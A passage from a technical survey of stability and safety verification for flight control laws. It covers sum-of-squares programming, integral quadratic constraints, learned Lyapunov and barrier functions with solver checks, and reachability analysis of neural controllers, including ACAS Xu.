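Software has since improved. *CaΣoS* (Cunis and Olucak, 2024) reports much shorter computation times than earlier toolboxes on region-of-attraction problems. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) adjusts V and the multiplier together instead of in turn, and includes the F/A-18 laws among its test cases.

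The limit on system size has moved less. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* still calls the growth of the matrix the main obstacle. In a test in *SCORE* (2026) with a ten-minute limit per problem, conventional SOS programming reached 20 states. The test system was linear, and an ordinary Lyapunov equation could handle one of that size almost instantly, so conventional SOS programming would probably handle fewer states for a nonlinear aircraft model. The paper's own method reached 500 states, but its guarantee is statistical.

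Recent aerospace work has instead extended SOS programming to more kinds of model. *Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification on Manifolds with Applications in Spacecraft Attitude Control* (2026) adapts it to spacecraft attitudes, which form a curved space. *SOS-based Stability Verification for Saturated INDI Control of Hybrid-VTOL Aircraft* (2026) deals with the pitch rate of an aircraft that takes off vertically. It represents the limits on the controls exactly, with polynomial equations and inequalities, and requires V to fall from one time step to the next. Its certificate therefore accounts for the control limits and the flight computer's discrete time steps, both of which the F/A-18 model left out.

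## Integral quadratic constraints

SOS programming needs polynomial equations, but several parts of a flight control loop are not polynomial. These include control surface limits, computer delays, and activation functions, which are the fixed curves that a network's neurons apply to weighted sums of their inputs. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is an inequality on the input and output signals of such a component. The engineer separates the closed loop into a linear part and the nonpolynomial component, then describes that component only by its inequality. A stability proof then covers everything that satisfies the inequality, including the real component.

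### One neuron in the loop

Take the system

x′ = −x + bw, with w = φ(x)

where φ is an activation function whose curve lies between the horizontal axis and the line φ = x. Control theorists say that φ is in the sector [0, 1]. The common ReLU function, which outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, is in this sector. So is tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and +1. The sector condition is equivalent to the inequality w(x − w) ≥ 0.

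With V = x², V′ = −2x² + 2bxw, whose second term can have either sign. To use the inequality, choose a positive number λ and add 2λw(x − w), which is never negative:

−2x² + 2(b + λ)xw − 2λw²

If this sum is negative for every (x, w) other than (0, 0), V′ must be negative too. The sum is negative for all such pairs exactly when the matrix with rows (−2, b + λ) and (b + λ, −2λ) has only negative eigenvalues, which requires 4λ > (b + λ)². The best choice is λ = 2 − b, which reduces the condition to b < 1.

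The true limit is also b = 1. With the ReLU and a positive x, the equation is x′ = (b − 1)x, so x stays constant at b = 1 and grows for any larger b.

Whether the proof works for a given b depends on which inequality describes w. If the engineer knew only that |w| ≤ |x|, w could equal −x. With b = −5 this would give x′ = 4x, which is unstable, so the proof would have to fail for that b. The sector inequality rules out w = −x, and with it the proof works for every negative b.

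### The Megretski-Rantzer theorem

Many useful inequalities hold only over a whole motion, or are easier to state by frequency. The standard theorem for these comes from Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*. Let G be the linear part, which is stable, and Δ the troublesome component, which turns a signal v into w. Δ satisfies the IQC defined by a matrix Π(jω) if

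∫ z(jω)* Π(jω) z(jω) dω ≥ 0

for every input v of finite energy. Here z stacks the Fourier transforms of v and w, and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Π says how to weigh the two signals against each other at each frequency ω. If Δ has finite gain, the closed loop is stable when three conditions hold:

1. For every τ between 0 and 1, the loop of G and τΔ has a well-defined solution.
2. For every such τ, τΔ satisfies the IQC.
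3. For some ε > 0, [G(jω); I]* Π(jω) [G(jω); I] ≤ −εI at every frequency, where the semicolon means stacking.

Signals of Δ always satisfy the inequality, but the signals that G can produce violate it by a clear margin at every frequency, so the loop cannot sustain any motion. The proof scales Δ by τ. It starts at τ = 0, where Δ is absent and the loop is stable, and shows that the loop remains stable as τ increases to 1.

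For the one-neuron system, G(jω) = b/(1 + jω) and Π has rows (0, 1) and (1, −2). The third condition requires the real part of G(jω), which is b/(1 + ω²), to stay below 1 for all ω, so again b < 1.

An example with a delay shows what the frequency form adds. Suppose the undamaged roll plant has a gain of 2/3 and the roll-rate signal arrives τ seconds late, so that p′ = −p − 2p(t − τ). Let Δ be the component that outputs the difference between the late signal and the current one. At frequency ω, this difference is at most ωτ times as large as p, and never more than twice as large. With that bound, the theorem proves stability for delays up to 0.75 seconds, while the true limit is 1.21 seconds. The bound limits only the size of the difference, not its timing, so the proof also has to cover components that are more destabilizing than any delay.

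### The version with a storage function

The frequency theorem gives a finite gain from disturbances to responses. A certifier usually also wants to know where the aircraft can go on the way, and for that a time-domain version is more useful. The engineer passes v and w through a chosen linear filter with output r, and writes the constraint as

∫ rᵀMr dt ≥ 0

over every interval from zero to T. The proof then looks for a storage function V = xᵀPx, where x contains the states of the linear part and of the filter, such that

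V′ + rᵀMr ≤ −ε|x|²

Integrating from 0 to T gives V(T) ≤ V(0), because the integral of rᵀMr cannot be negative. A storage function works like a Lyapunov function, except that V may rise for a while if the constraint's integral is already positive enough to offset the rise. Since P and M appear linearly in the condition, a semidefinite program can search for both together.

Constraints that hold over every finite interval are called hard, and those that hold only over infinite time are called soft. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) explains that its storage-function proofs need hard constraints. Seiler, Packard and Balas point out in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* that the original theorem can be used with soft constraints. *Stability analysis by dynamic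 dissipation inequalities* (2018) works out a complete link between the two approaches.

### Many neurons

The usual analysis of a network uses one sector inequality per neuron, each with its own λ. Much of the conservatism comes from this separation, because the inequalities allow each neuron's output to lie anywhere in its sector regardless of the others.

Suppose two neurons receive the same input and their outputs cancel:

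x′ = −x + bφ(x) − bφ(x)

The real system is x′ = −x, which is stable for any b. The separate inequalities allow the first neuron to output x while the second outputs zero, so the proof works only for b between −1 and 1.

An inequality that links pairs of neurons removes the problem. If φ has a slope between 0 and 1 everywhere, two neurons with inputs v₁ and v₂ and outputs w₁ and w₂ satisfy (w₁ − w₂)(v₁ − v₂ − w₁ + w₂) ≥ 0, which forces the outputs to be equal when the inputs are equal. But each pair has its own inequality, so a network with 64 neurons has 2,016 of them.

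### Local sectors

Sector bounds also become tighter if the signals stay small. For example, the damaged roll plant has a = +1 and an aileron that stops at 20 degrees. The aileron's limit is in the sector [0, 1]. No stability proof can use this sector, because it includes an aileron that never moves, and the damaged aircraft is unstable without feedback. While |p| stays below P, however, the aileron delivers at least a fraction 20/(kP) of the commanded deflection. For any gain k above 1/3, V = p² then decreases as long as P is below 60.

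This gives a region of attraction of 60 degrees per second in either direction, exactly the limit of the aileron's control authority. The argument isn't circular, because a roll rate that starts below P never reaches it.

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) does the same for a complete network with fixed weights. The analyst picks a bound δ on how far the inputs to the first layer may stray from their trim values. That bound limits the first layer's outputs, which limit the second layer's inputs, and so on. If a tanh neuron's input stays within ±0.6 of zero, its input-output curve lies between lines of slope 0.90 and 1, a much narrower sector than [0, 1].

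A semidefinite program then searches for an ellipsoid of states in which V decreases at every time step. Another matrix inequality keeps the ellipsoid inside the region where the first-layer inputs obey the bound. Any trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid therefore stays there, so the sectors remain valid and the trajectory converges to trim. A larger δ leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, which makes the proof harder. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values.

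Their second theorem lets the plant contain uncertain parts described by hard IQCs. They tried it on two simulated systems. Each had a controller with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning and updated every 20 milliseconds.

The first was an inverted pendulum half a metre long with a motor limited to 0.7 newton metres. They kept gravity's linear effect in the linear part and bounded the rest, which assumes the angle stays within 0.73 radians, or about 42 degrees. With δ = 0.1, the program found an ellipse of safe starting states inside those limits. By a static calculation, the motor could hold the pendulum at up to about 72 degrees, so the certificate may exclude much of the recoverable range.

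The second example was a car keeping its lane at 28 metres per second, with four states and a steering limit of 30 degrees. They allowed the actual steering angle to differ from the commanded one by any stable linear dynamics with a gain of up to 10%. They trained the controller on curved roads but analysed it only on a straight one.

In the car test, Yin and colleagues compared sector bounds alone with sector bounds plus an "off-by-one" IQC, which uses the limits on a neuron's slope to relate its values at one time step to those at the next. Sector bounds alone would let a neuron's output change sharply within the sector while its input barely changed. With δ = 0.6, adding the IQC raised the determinant of the inverse of the ellipsoid's matrix from 320,000 to 1.1 million. Yin and colleagues describe this determinant as proportional to the volume, but volume is proportional to its square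 root, so the certified region grew by a factor of about 1.9 rather than 3.4. The largest δ for which a proof existed rose from 0.67 to 1.4. The IQC also makes the problem much larger, because it adds a state for each neuron, here 64 on top of the car's four.

### Training for a certificate, and larger networks

If analysis after training fails, the engineer doesn't know whether the controller is unsafe or the inequalities are too loose. Several groups therefore include the constraint in the training. This is harder than analysis because the network's weights are also unknown, and they multiply the unknown entries of P. The product sV causes the same difficulty in the SOS search.

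*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) alternates ordinary training with a step that projects the controller onto the set satisfying an IQC-based matrix inequality. Its examples are a pendulum and a flexible rod. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller and its certificate together. It uses constraints that hold at each instant, which describe actuator lags and delays poorly because these have memory. It leaves the extension to IQCs for future work.

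*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) separates training from proof. The engineer trains the network in simulation, freezes it and looks for a certificate. If the search finds none, the engineer retrains with a penalty, changes the architecture or starts again from a linear controller that already has a certificate. The paper cautions that clipping the commands during training does not prove that they stay within limits at every state, and that a controller without a certificate is supported only by simulation.

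Network size remains a problem because the matrix in the basic analysis has a row for each plant state and each neuron, so two layers of 256 neurons give more than 500 rows. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), engineers can either keep every neuron in the analysis, which takes more computing time and memory, or replace the whole network with a single number, its largest gain. The second option scales to large networks but discards information about how the network and the plant interact, as |w| ≤ |x| did in the one-neuron example.

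Much of this recent work uses incremental constraints, which compare a component's responses to two different inputs. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses local incremental constraints to design controllers for loops that contain neural networks. It accepts some conservatism so that a computer can solve the design conditions.

There is little evidence on neural controllers for aircraft. The method works in the pendulum and car examples, which use networks of 64 neurons and plants with up to four states. A flight controller would need certificates that hold across a range of speeds and altitudes and account for actuators, delays and structural modes.

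### Why adaptation is difficult

In the basic MRAC law, the troublesome component is the product w = (k − k*)p, where the gain follows k′ = γep. This component does satisfy one quadratic inequality. Because ew equals (k − k*)k′/γ,

∫ ew dt ≥ −(k(0) − k*)²/2γ

over any interval that starts at time zero. Components of this kind are called passive, since apart from a fixed initial store they cannot supply energy. The inequality contains the same cancellation as the Lyapunov proof, and for the lag-free roll plant it is enough to prove stability.

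Passivity limits the timing of w relative to e but not the size of w. A proof that relies on passivity alone therefore requires that the linear part's response never lag its input by more than 90 degrees. The equation e′ = −3e − 3w, which includes no filter or actuator lag, meets this condition. The lags from a filter and an actuator can add up to 180 degrees, and the proof then fails.

An engineer would normally combine passivity with a bound on the size of w, but the multiplication rules out such a bound here. Suppose k starts at k* and the pilot commands nothing, so that e = p. Doubling the roll rate throughout makes the change in k four times larger and w eight times larger. This multiplies ∫p² by 4 and ∫w² by 64, so any bound of the form ∫w² ≤ c∫p² that holds for small motions fails for large enough ones. The map from p to w therefore does not have the finite gain that the Megretski-Rantzer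 theorem requires.

Projection avoids this by keeping k between 0 and a limit K. The product kp then satisfies a sector inequality, whatever rule updates k. For the undamaged roll plant with a 50-millisecond actuator lag, the theorem's frequency condition proves stability for any K below 10.5, even if the gain jumps. Quadratic Lyapunov functions gave about the same limit, and neither proof can cover an aircraft that needs adaptation to be stable. IQCs that also use a limit on how fast k changes can prove more, as gain-dependent Lyapunov functions do. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *On Integral Quadratic Constraint Theory and Robust Control of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, develops new IQC theorems for uncertain systems that vary with time.

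Reinforcement-learning researchers tried a similar approach early on. Kretchmar's dissertation at Colorado State University covered neural controllers with stability guarantees for both fixed weights and weights that change during learning. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, Anderson, Young and colleagues put a learning agent in parallel with an engineered controller, and used one IQC for the tanh curves and another for the time-varying weights. Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007) studied networks with internal memory in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Wang (2015) used IQCs to find the range within which a learning controller's parameters can be adjusted while keeping its stability guarantee.

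In such a scheme, learning may move the weights freely inside the certified range. If they reach its edge, the computer can calculate a new range around the current weights. But each range may have a different V, so frequent changes of range bring back the difficulty with frozen-time analysis. A proof for the whole learning period would have to limit how often the range changes.

No one seems to have published an IQC proof for a complete MRAC flight control law, with both products kept and the actuators included.

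### What has been done for real aircraft

Seiler, Dorobantu and Balas, in *Robustness Analysis of an L1 Adaptive Controller*, studied the pitch axis of an adaptive law flown on NASA's GTM. It is an L1 law, like the one Tao and colleagues used on the F-16 model, and it estimates disturbances by multiplying its prediction error by a constant matrix. The law was easier to analyse because it is almost linear. It contains no product of an adapted gain and a state, so in most flight conditions ordinary linear analysis applies and no IQC is needed. Most forms of MRAC do contain such products, in both the adaptive law and the control law.

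In the first flight test, in September 2009, the elevator command oscillated at 1.4 to 2 hertz after the adaptive law was switched on. The designers had met NASA's requirement that the loop tolerate an extra 60 milliseconds of delay, but on a model whose elevator actuator had twice the real bandwidth and no delay of its own. Linear analysis with corrected models showed that the margins had been too small. A redesigned version flew successfully in March and June 2010. A correct IQC certificate based on the first actuator model would not have revealed the problem either, unless the engineers had made the model's uncertainty large enough to include the real actuator.

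The most developed IQC work on aircraft deals with small unmanned aircraft, whose control laws are designed before flight. Palframan (2016), in *Robust Control Design and Analysis for Small Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, analysed path-following controllers for a small Telemaster aircraft, including one scheduled on the path's curvature. Fry and Farhood (2020), in *A Comprehensive Analytical Tool for Control Validation of Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aircraft*, developed the framework further as an aid to certification. They collect the uncertain parts of the aircraft model in one block, connect it to a known linear model, and analyse the loop for everything the block may contain.

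Flight data are the obvious check on the size of that block. *Reconstructions of physical flight*, by Palframan, Fry and Farhood, presents flights of three controllers in winds from calm to strong and compares some of the flights with simulations. The comparison can show that a model is wrong or its uncertainty too small, as the GTM's first flight did, but agreement in a few flights does not show that the block contains every aircraft and wind the controller will meet.

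## Learned Lyapunov functions checked by a solver

The IQC proofs for neural controllers used a quadratic V, a form that engineers can search for with a semidefinite program. A neural network can represent more complicated functions, so engineers can also train one to serve as V, often together with the controller. Training uses only sampled states, so it doesn't prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a region. A separate program, the checker, then tries to prove this for a stated region. If it finds a state that violates the conditions, called a counterexample, the engineer adds that state to the training data and trains again.

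### One round of training and checking

The damaged roll plant, p′ = p + 3δ, has an aileron that stops at 20 degrees. In this example, the controller is a single neuron, δ = −c tanh(p/10), where training sets c. Because the plant has only one state, V = p² is good enough, and only c has to be learned. The roll rate should decay to zero from any value up to 40 degrees per second, so p′ must be negative for every positive p up to 40. The case of negative roll rates follows by symmetry.

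1. The training program samples some roll rates, all of which happen to be below 25. It settles on c = 10, which makes p′ negative at every sample.
2. The checker searches the whole range for a state with p′ ≥ 0. It returns p = 40, where p′ is +10.
3. The training program adds this state to its data and raises c to 15.
4. The checker searches again and proves that no counterexample exists.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained V and the controller together in this way. They started from a conventional linear controller and penalised any sampled state where V was not positive or V′ was not negative. For an inverted pendulum, learning took 26 seconds and checking took less than a second. For a hovering ducted fan with six states, learning took 24 minutes and checking took 51 seconds, but they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the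 solver.

Running a full checker in every round is slow. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, instead find counterexamples by following the gradient towards larger violations. This search is faster but can miss counterexamples, so they run the full checker after training. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, also include the checker's bounds in the training objective, which favours networks that are easy to verify.

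### Barrier functions

Some requirements are only that the aircraft stay within a limit, and a barrier function can prove this without proving that the aircraft returns to trim. A barrier function h is zero or positive at safe states and negative elsewhere. For some positive constant α, it must satisfy h′ ≥ −αh at every safe state. This lets h fall while the aircraft is well inside the safe set, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge, so no motion that starts in the safe set can leave it.

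Suppose the roll rate p must stay below 30 degrees per second in either direction. With the fixed gain of 2/3 and a pilot command r, p′ = (a − 2)p + 3r. The function h = 900 − p² satisfies the condition with α = 1 for every a between −1 and +1 and every r between −10 and +10. The pilot can therefore move the stick in any way that keeps r within that range.

A control barrier function requires only that at least one permitted command satisfy the inequality at each safe state. This proves a safe command exists, but not that a given neural controller will output it.

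### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver for real arithmetic, such as dReal, searches for values that violate the desired condition. For the roll controller, it would search for a p between 0.1 and 40 with p′ ≥ 0. It can handle sines, tanh and products, but it works with a small numerical tolerance.

dReal's tolerance affects only one of its two answers. If dReal reports no solution, the condition holds at every state in the region. If it reports a solution, that solution may satisfy only a slightly loosened version of the query, so the counterexample may be false. Chang and colleagues point out that a false counterexample only adds a training sample.

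These solvers become much slower as the functions become more complicated. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours on systems with two states, and returned no answer for a cart balancing a pole, a system with four states.

### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program gives each ReLU neuron a yes-or-no variable for whether it outputs its input or zero. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. The solver can search the combinations for the worst violation without testing each one, and the result is exact apart from rounding.

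The plant must also be piecewise linear, but aircraft dynamics are not. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) approximated the plant with a second network, so their proof applies to that network rather than to the original equations.

Similar exact methods exist for barrier functions made of ReLU neurons. *SEEV* (2024) examines the linear pieces that meet the edge of the safe set and trains the barrier function to have fewer of them. Its exact check does not extend to other activation functions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, so a function that fails it is not a valid barrier.

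### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

The third kind of checker computes guaranteed bounds over a whole box of states. If the bounds are too loose to determine whether the Lyapunov conditions hold, it splits the box and recomputes the bounds on each part, a procedure called branch-and-bound.

For the roll controller with c = 15, p′ = p − 45 tanh(p/10). When p is between 0.1 and 40, p is at most 40 and tanh(p/10) is at least 0.01. This shows only that p′ is below 39.6. But the same calculation gives a negative bound on each of five smaller intervals: 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4 to 1.7, 1.7 to 7, 7 to 27 and 27 to 40. Together, these bounds prove the condition.

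Straight-line bounds work better than simple ranges. For positive p, the tanh curve lies above the line that joins its values at 0 and 40, so p′ is at most −0.12p over the whole range, and the range does not need to be split. The line bound is tighter because it uses the same value of p in both terms, whereas the simple ranges allowed p to be 40 in one term and 0.1 in the other.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the checker α,β-CROWN does this for a complete closed loop. The checker bounds each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and combines these bounds from the output back to the input. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time. The checker either verifies the condition, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. As in SOS programming, rounding could matter if the condition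 holds only narrowly.

α,β-CROWN took about four seconds on the two-state systems that took dReal minutes or hours. The number of boxes still grows quickly with the number of states. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses limits on the function's derivatives to tighten the bounds, which reduces the number of boxes, but each box requires more computation.

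A region of attraction is normally a level set of V, while α,β-CROWN works on boxes. Yang and colleagues therefore use it to prove that, for every state in a box, either V is above the chosen level or V decreases and the next state stays in the box. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box, including at states outside the level set.

### The gap around the trim point

Most of these checks leave out a small neighbourhood of the trim point. V′ is zero at trim and very close to zero beside it, so a tolerance or a slightly loose bound can make its sign impossible to determine there. In the interval calculation above, each further interval would reach only about 4.5 times closer to zero, so no finite number of intervals would reach zero itself.

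Chang and colleagues exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the solver's check and call the disturbances inside it physically insignificant. By their formula, the pendulum's ball has a radius of 0.2, which allows a tilt of about 11 degrees. A tilt that large is hard to call insignificant for an aircraft.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* excludes a small level set from the check instead. If V falls everywhere between this set and a larger one, and no motion leaves the box, every motion that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one and stays there. The theorem does not prove the motion then settles at trim. In the examples with a complete check of this kind, the excluded set was less than 0.1% of the certified region.

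Linearisation can often prove stability in the excluded region near trim. There, the roll controller gives p′ ≈ −3.5p, with an error of at most 0.015p³, so p′ is negative for every positive p up to 15, which includes the excluded range below 0.1. With several states, an engineer can take a quadratic V for the linearised closed loop, bound the neglected terms, and show that the excluded set lies inside the region where V decreases.

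All of this requires the trim point to be an equilibrium of the closed loop, and a trained network may output a slightly wrong command there. If an error in the roll controller added 0.2 to p′, the roll rate would settle at about 0.06 degrees per second instead of zero. A check that excluded everything below 0.1 would still pass.

Yang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the network's output at trim and adding the correct command. The two-stage paper found that two earlier methods did not handle the problem properly. The code that Chang and colleagues released for a vehicle following a circular path forced the steering to zero at the target state, although staying on a circle needs constant, nonzero steering.

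### Results for quadrotors

Planar quadrotors, which move only in a vertical plane, are the most common flight example. The table gives the main results. Volumes can be compared only between systems with the same number of states.

| System | States | Work | What the check proved | Certified volume | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar quadrotor, state known | 6 | Yang and colleagues | Return to hover | 3.29 | 1.1 hours |
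| Planar quadrotor, state known | 6 | Shi and colleagues | Return to hover | 54.4 | 49 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Yang and colleagues | Return to set height | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Shi and colleagues | Return to set height | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 hours |
| Planar quadrotor, continuous time | 6 | *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* | Stays inside one level set | Not given | 58 hours |
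| Full quadrotor, continuous time | 12 | *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* | Nothing | None | None |

Yang and colleagues used small controllers, with two layers of eight neurons, and a quadratic Lyapunov function for both of their quadrotors. In the lidar example, the controller receives six distance readings and a second network estimates the state. Four of the eight states describe the aircraft's motion, and the other four are the errors in the estimates. The proof assumes no sensor noise.

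Shi and colleagues certified about 1% of the volume of their six-state box, which allowed position errors of 75 centimetres and any pitch angle. A box with sides 46% as long would have the same volume as the certified region. Their lidar box was much smaller, allowing 10 centimetres of height error and 36 degrees of pitch, and they certified about 0.1% of it. The checker went through 154 million boxes for the six-state system and 2.7 billion for the lidar system. Both short checking times depend on reusing the boxes from training. Without them, the lidar check had not finished after 12 hours.

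The first four rows use discrete-time models, in which the checker compares V at one time step with V at the next. In continuous time it must bound V′, which involves many products that linear functions enclose only loosely. This explains much of the difference between 49 seconds and 58 hours.

For the full quadrotor, more than a million simulated flights from the proposed region all returned to hover, but longer gradient searches often found states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. Because of these violations, V does not prove that the controller is stable in that region, though it may be.

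### Does a checked certificate make training irrelevant?

If the solver's check succeeds, nobody has to trust the training, just as nobody has to trust the search that produced an SOS certificate. To that extent, a learned controller is no harder to accept than one designed by hand.

But a solver's result is reliable only if the condition it checks is coded correctly. Yang and colleagues found a mistake in earlier mixed-integer work by Wu and colleagues on a six-state model of a vertical take-off aircraft. The check was meant to skip only states with all six coordinates within 0.1 of trim, but the code skipped every state with at least one coordinate that close. In a box extending to 1 in each direction, this left 47% of the volume unchecked instead of one millionth. With the mistake corrected, the training no longer succeeded.

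A certificate also depends on the model. The roll certificate assumes *a* = 1. If damage raises *a* to 1.2, a roll at 40 degrees per second grows, although the proof for *a* = 1 is still correct. The engineer can add *a* as an input to the check, and the controller then passes for every *a* from −1 to 1.1. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a small ReLU network in place of the planar quadrotor's equations, so a proof on that benchmark doesn't carry over to the equations unless someone also bounds the network's error.

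The same difficulty arises when the plant is unknown. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022), Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues trained one network to model the plant and another to supply V. According to *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), extending the method to unknown plants relies on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how quickly a function can change between data points. Such bounds are hard to justify for a damaged wing that nobody has measured.

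Retraining voids the certificate, because the proof applies to one set of weights. Repeating the check on the ground may be easy. For the six-state quadrotor, Shi and colleagues needed 1.5 hours to train the controller and 49 seconds to check it. But 49 seconds is too long to wait after every update when a controller learns in flight, so the proof has to cover every set of weights the controller might reach.

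For the roll controller, the engineer can treat the weight c as another input. The check passes for every c from 14 to 20, and since V = p² does not depend on c, the weight may change at any speed within that range. The six-state quadrotor's controller has 146 weights and biases, so with the same approach the box would have 152 dimensions instead of six.

An engineer could also treat the effect of weight changes as a bounded disturbance. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a suitable theorem for disturbances in general. Suppose V falls by at least 10% at each time step, apart from an increase of at most v caused by the disturbance. If v is no more than 10% of the level that defines the certified set, the state stays in the set. The engineer would have to show that every permitted weight change keeps v within this limit, and the result would not guarantee a return to trim. The quadrotor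 results in the table all assume fixed weights.

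## Reachability analysis of neural controllers

Unlike the Lyapunov and barrier methods, reachability analysis does not require finding a suitable function. It follows every possible motion from a set of starting states, one control period at a time. The reachable set contains all the states the closed loop can enter from those starting states within a given time. If none of these states is unsafe, the controller is safe for that long.

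Tools can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute a larger set that contains it, called an over-approximation. For each control period, a tool does three things:

1. It bounds the commands the network can output for the current set of states.
2. It bounds the plant's motion while the computer holds those commands.
3. It takes the set at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

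The method is sound if no step leaves out a possible motion. When the over-approximation includes an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may be unable to reach that state. The second step should cover the whole control period, not only its end, because the aircraft keeps moving between updates. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) therefore defines reachable sets for intervals of time as well as for single instants.

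### How intervals lose track of the roll rate

Take the undamaged roll plant in steps of 0.1 seconds, with u as the aileron command. In each step, p becomes approximately 0.9p + 0.3u. The controller is a network of two ReLU neurons,

u = −0.5 relu(p) + 0.5 relu(−p)

which equals −0.5p for every p.

Suppose the roll rate p starts between 8 and 10 degrees per second. Interval arithmetic gives a command u between −5 and −4, so 0.3u lies between −1.5 and −1.2. The term 0.9p lies between 7.2 and 9. Adding the two ranges gives a range of 5.7 to 7.8 for the new roll rate, which is slightly wider than the starting range. But substituting u = −0.5p shows that the new roll rate is 0.75p, so the exact range is 6 to 7.5.

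The intervals are too wide because interval analysis lets p be 10 in one term and 8 in the other, which is called the dependency problem. Here it widens the interval by 5% at each step, while the true set shrinks by 25%. After 4.8 seconds the interval includes roll rates above 10, although the true roll rate is almost zero. Interval analysis therefore cannot prove that this very stable closed loop stays within its starting limit for five seconds.

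Splitting the starting range into twenty equal pieces narrows the result of the first step to between 5.985 and 7.515, close to the exact answer. But splitting each of four states this way would make 160,000 boxes.

### What each representation keeps

A box of intervals records the range of each state but not the relations between states. It also fits loosely when the motion rotates the set, since a square turned by 45 degrees needs a box 41% wider. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) think this wrapping error is probably why their box-based tool did worse than a competing tool on vehicles that turn.

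A zonotope represents a set as a centre plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Different quantities can share these numbers, which preserves the linear relations between them. In the roll example, the roll rate is p = 9 + s, with s between −1 and 1. The command is then −4.5 − 0.5s and the next roll rate is 6.75 + 0.75s, which has an exact range of 6 to 7.5.

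Zonotopes lose accuracy where a ReLU neuron may be on or off. If p lies between −1 and 3, the tool must enclose each neuron's bent curve between two parallel lines and add a new independent variable for the error. The computed range for the next roll rate is then −0.86 to 2.36. The exact range is −0.75 to 2.25, and intervals would give −1.35 to 2.85.

A star set adds linear inequalities on the shared numbers. These let a tool cut the set at p = 0 and treat each part exactly, because the neuron is linear on each side. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that star sets can give the exact reachable set for a ReLU network and a linear plant, but that this takes a lot of computation when the starting set is large. Each neuron that may be on or off can double the number of stars. A nonlinear plant also bends the flat sides of a star, so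 the result is no longer exact.

Taylor models can follow that bending. They describe the state by a polynomial in the shared numbers, plus a small interval for everything the polynomial omits. Suppose the cubic roll equation, x′ = −x + x³, starts at x = 0.5 + 0.1s. One step of 0.1 seconds gives

0.4625 + 0.0975s + 0.0015s² + 0.0001s³

A second-degree Taylor model keeps the first three terms and replaces the last with an interval of ±0.0001. This interval no longer depends on s, so it can grow from step to step like the intervals in the roll example. A higher degree makes the interval smaller but takes more computation.

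### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. It does not carry out the turns, so it is not a flight control law in the narrow sense. The original logic was a large lookup table. Researchers proposed replacing it with 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, which need about a thousandth of the storage.

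Much of the research on these networks checks single outputs, such as whether a network commands a turn when another aircraft, the intruder, approaches from straight ahead. A correct output does not prove that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds and what the networks advise next.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, analysed the closed loop for two simplified systems of their own, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They used network verifiers to bound the advice the networks could give, then worked out every way an encounter could develop. The model allowed for aircraft that followed the advice inexactly. For example, a weak left turn could be at any rate from 1 to 2 degrees per second. They proved both systems safe within certain limits on the aircraft's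 manoeuvres, and found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits. The method can also include pilot delay and sensor error. The HorizontalCAS model fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, and the VerticalCAS analysis assumed that the intruder flew level.

Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves, over their full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions all favour the system, so a collision under them is hard to blame on harsh conditions.

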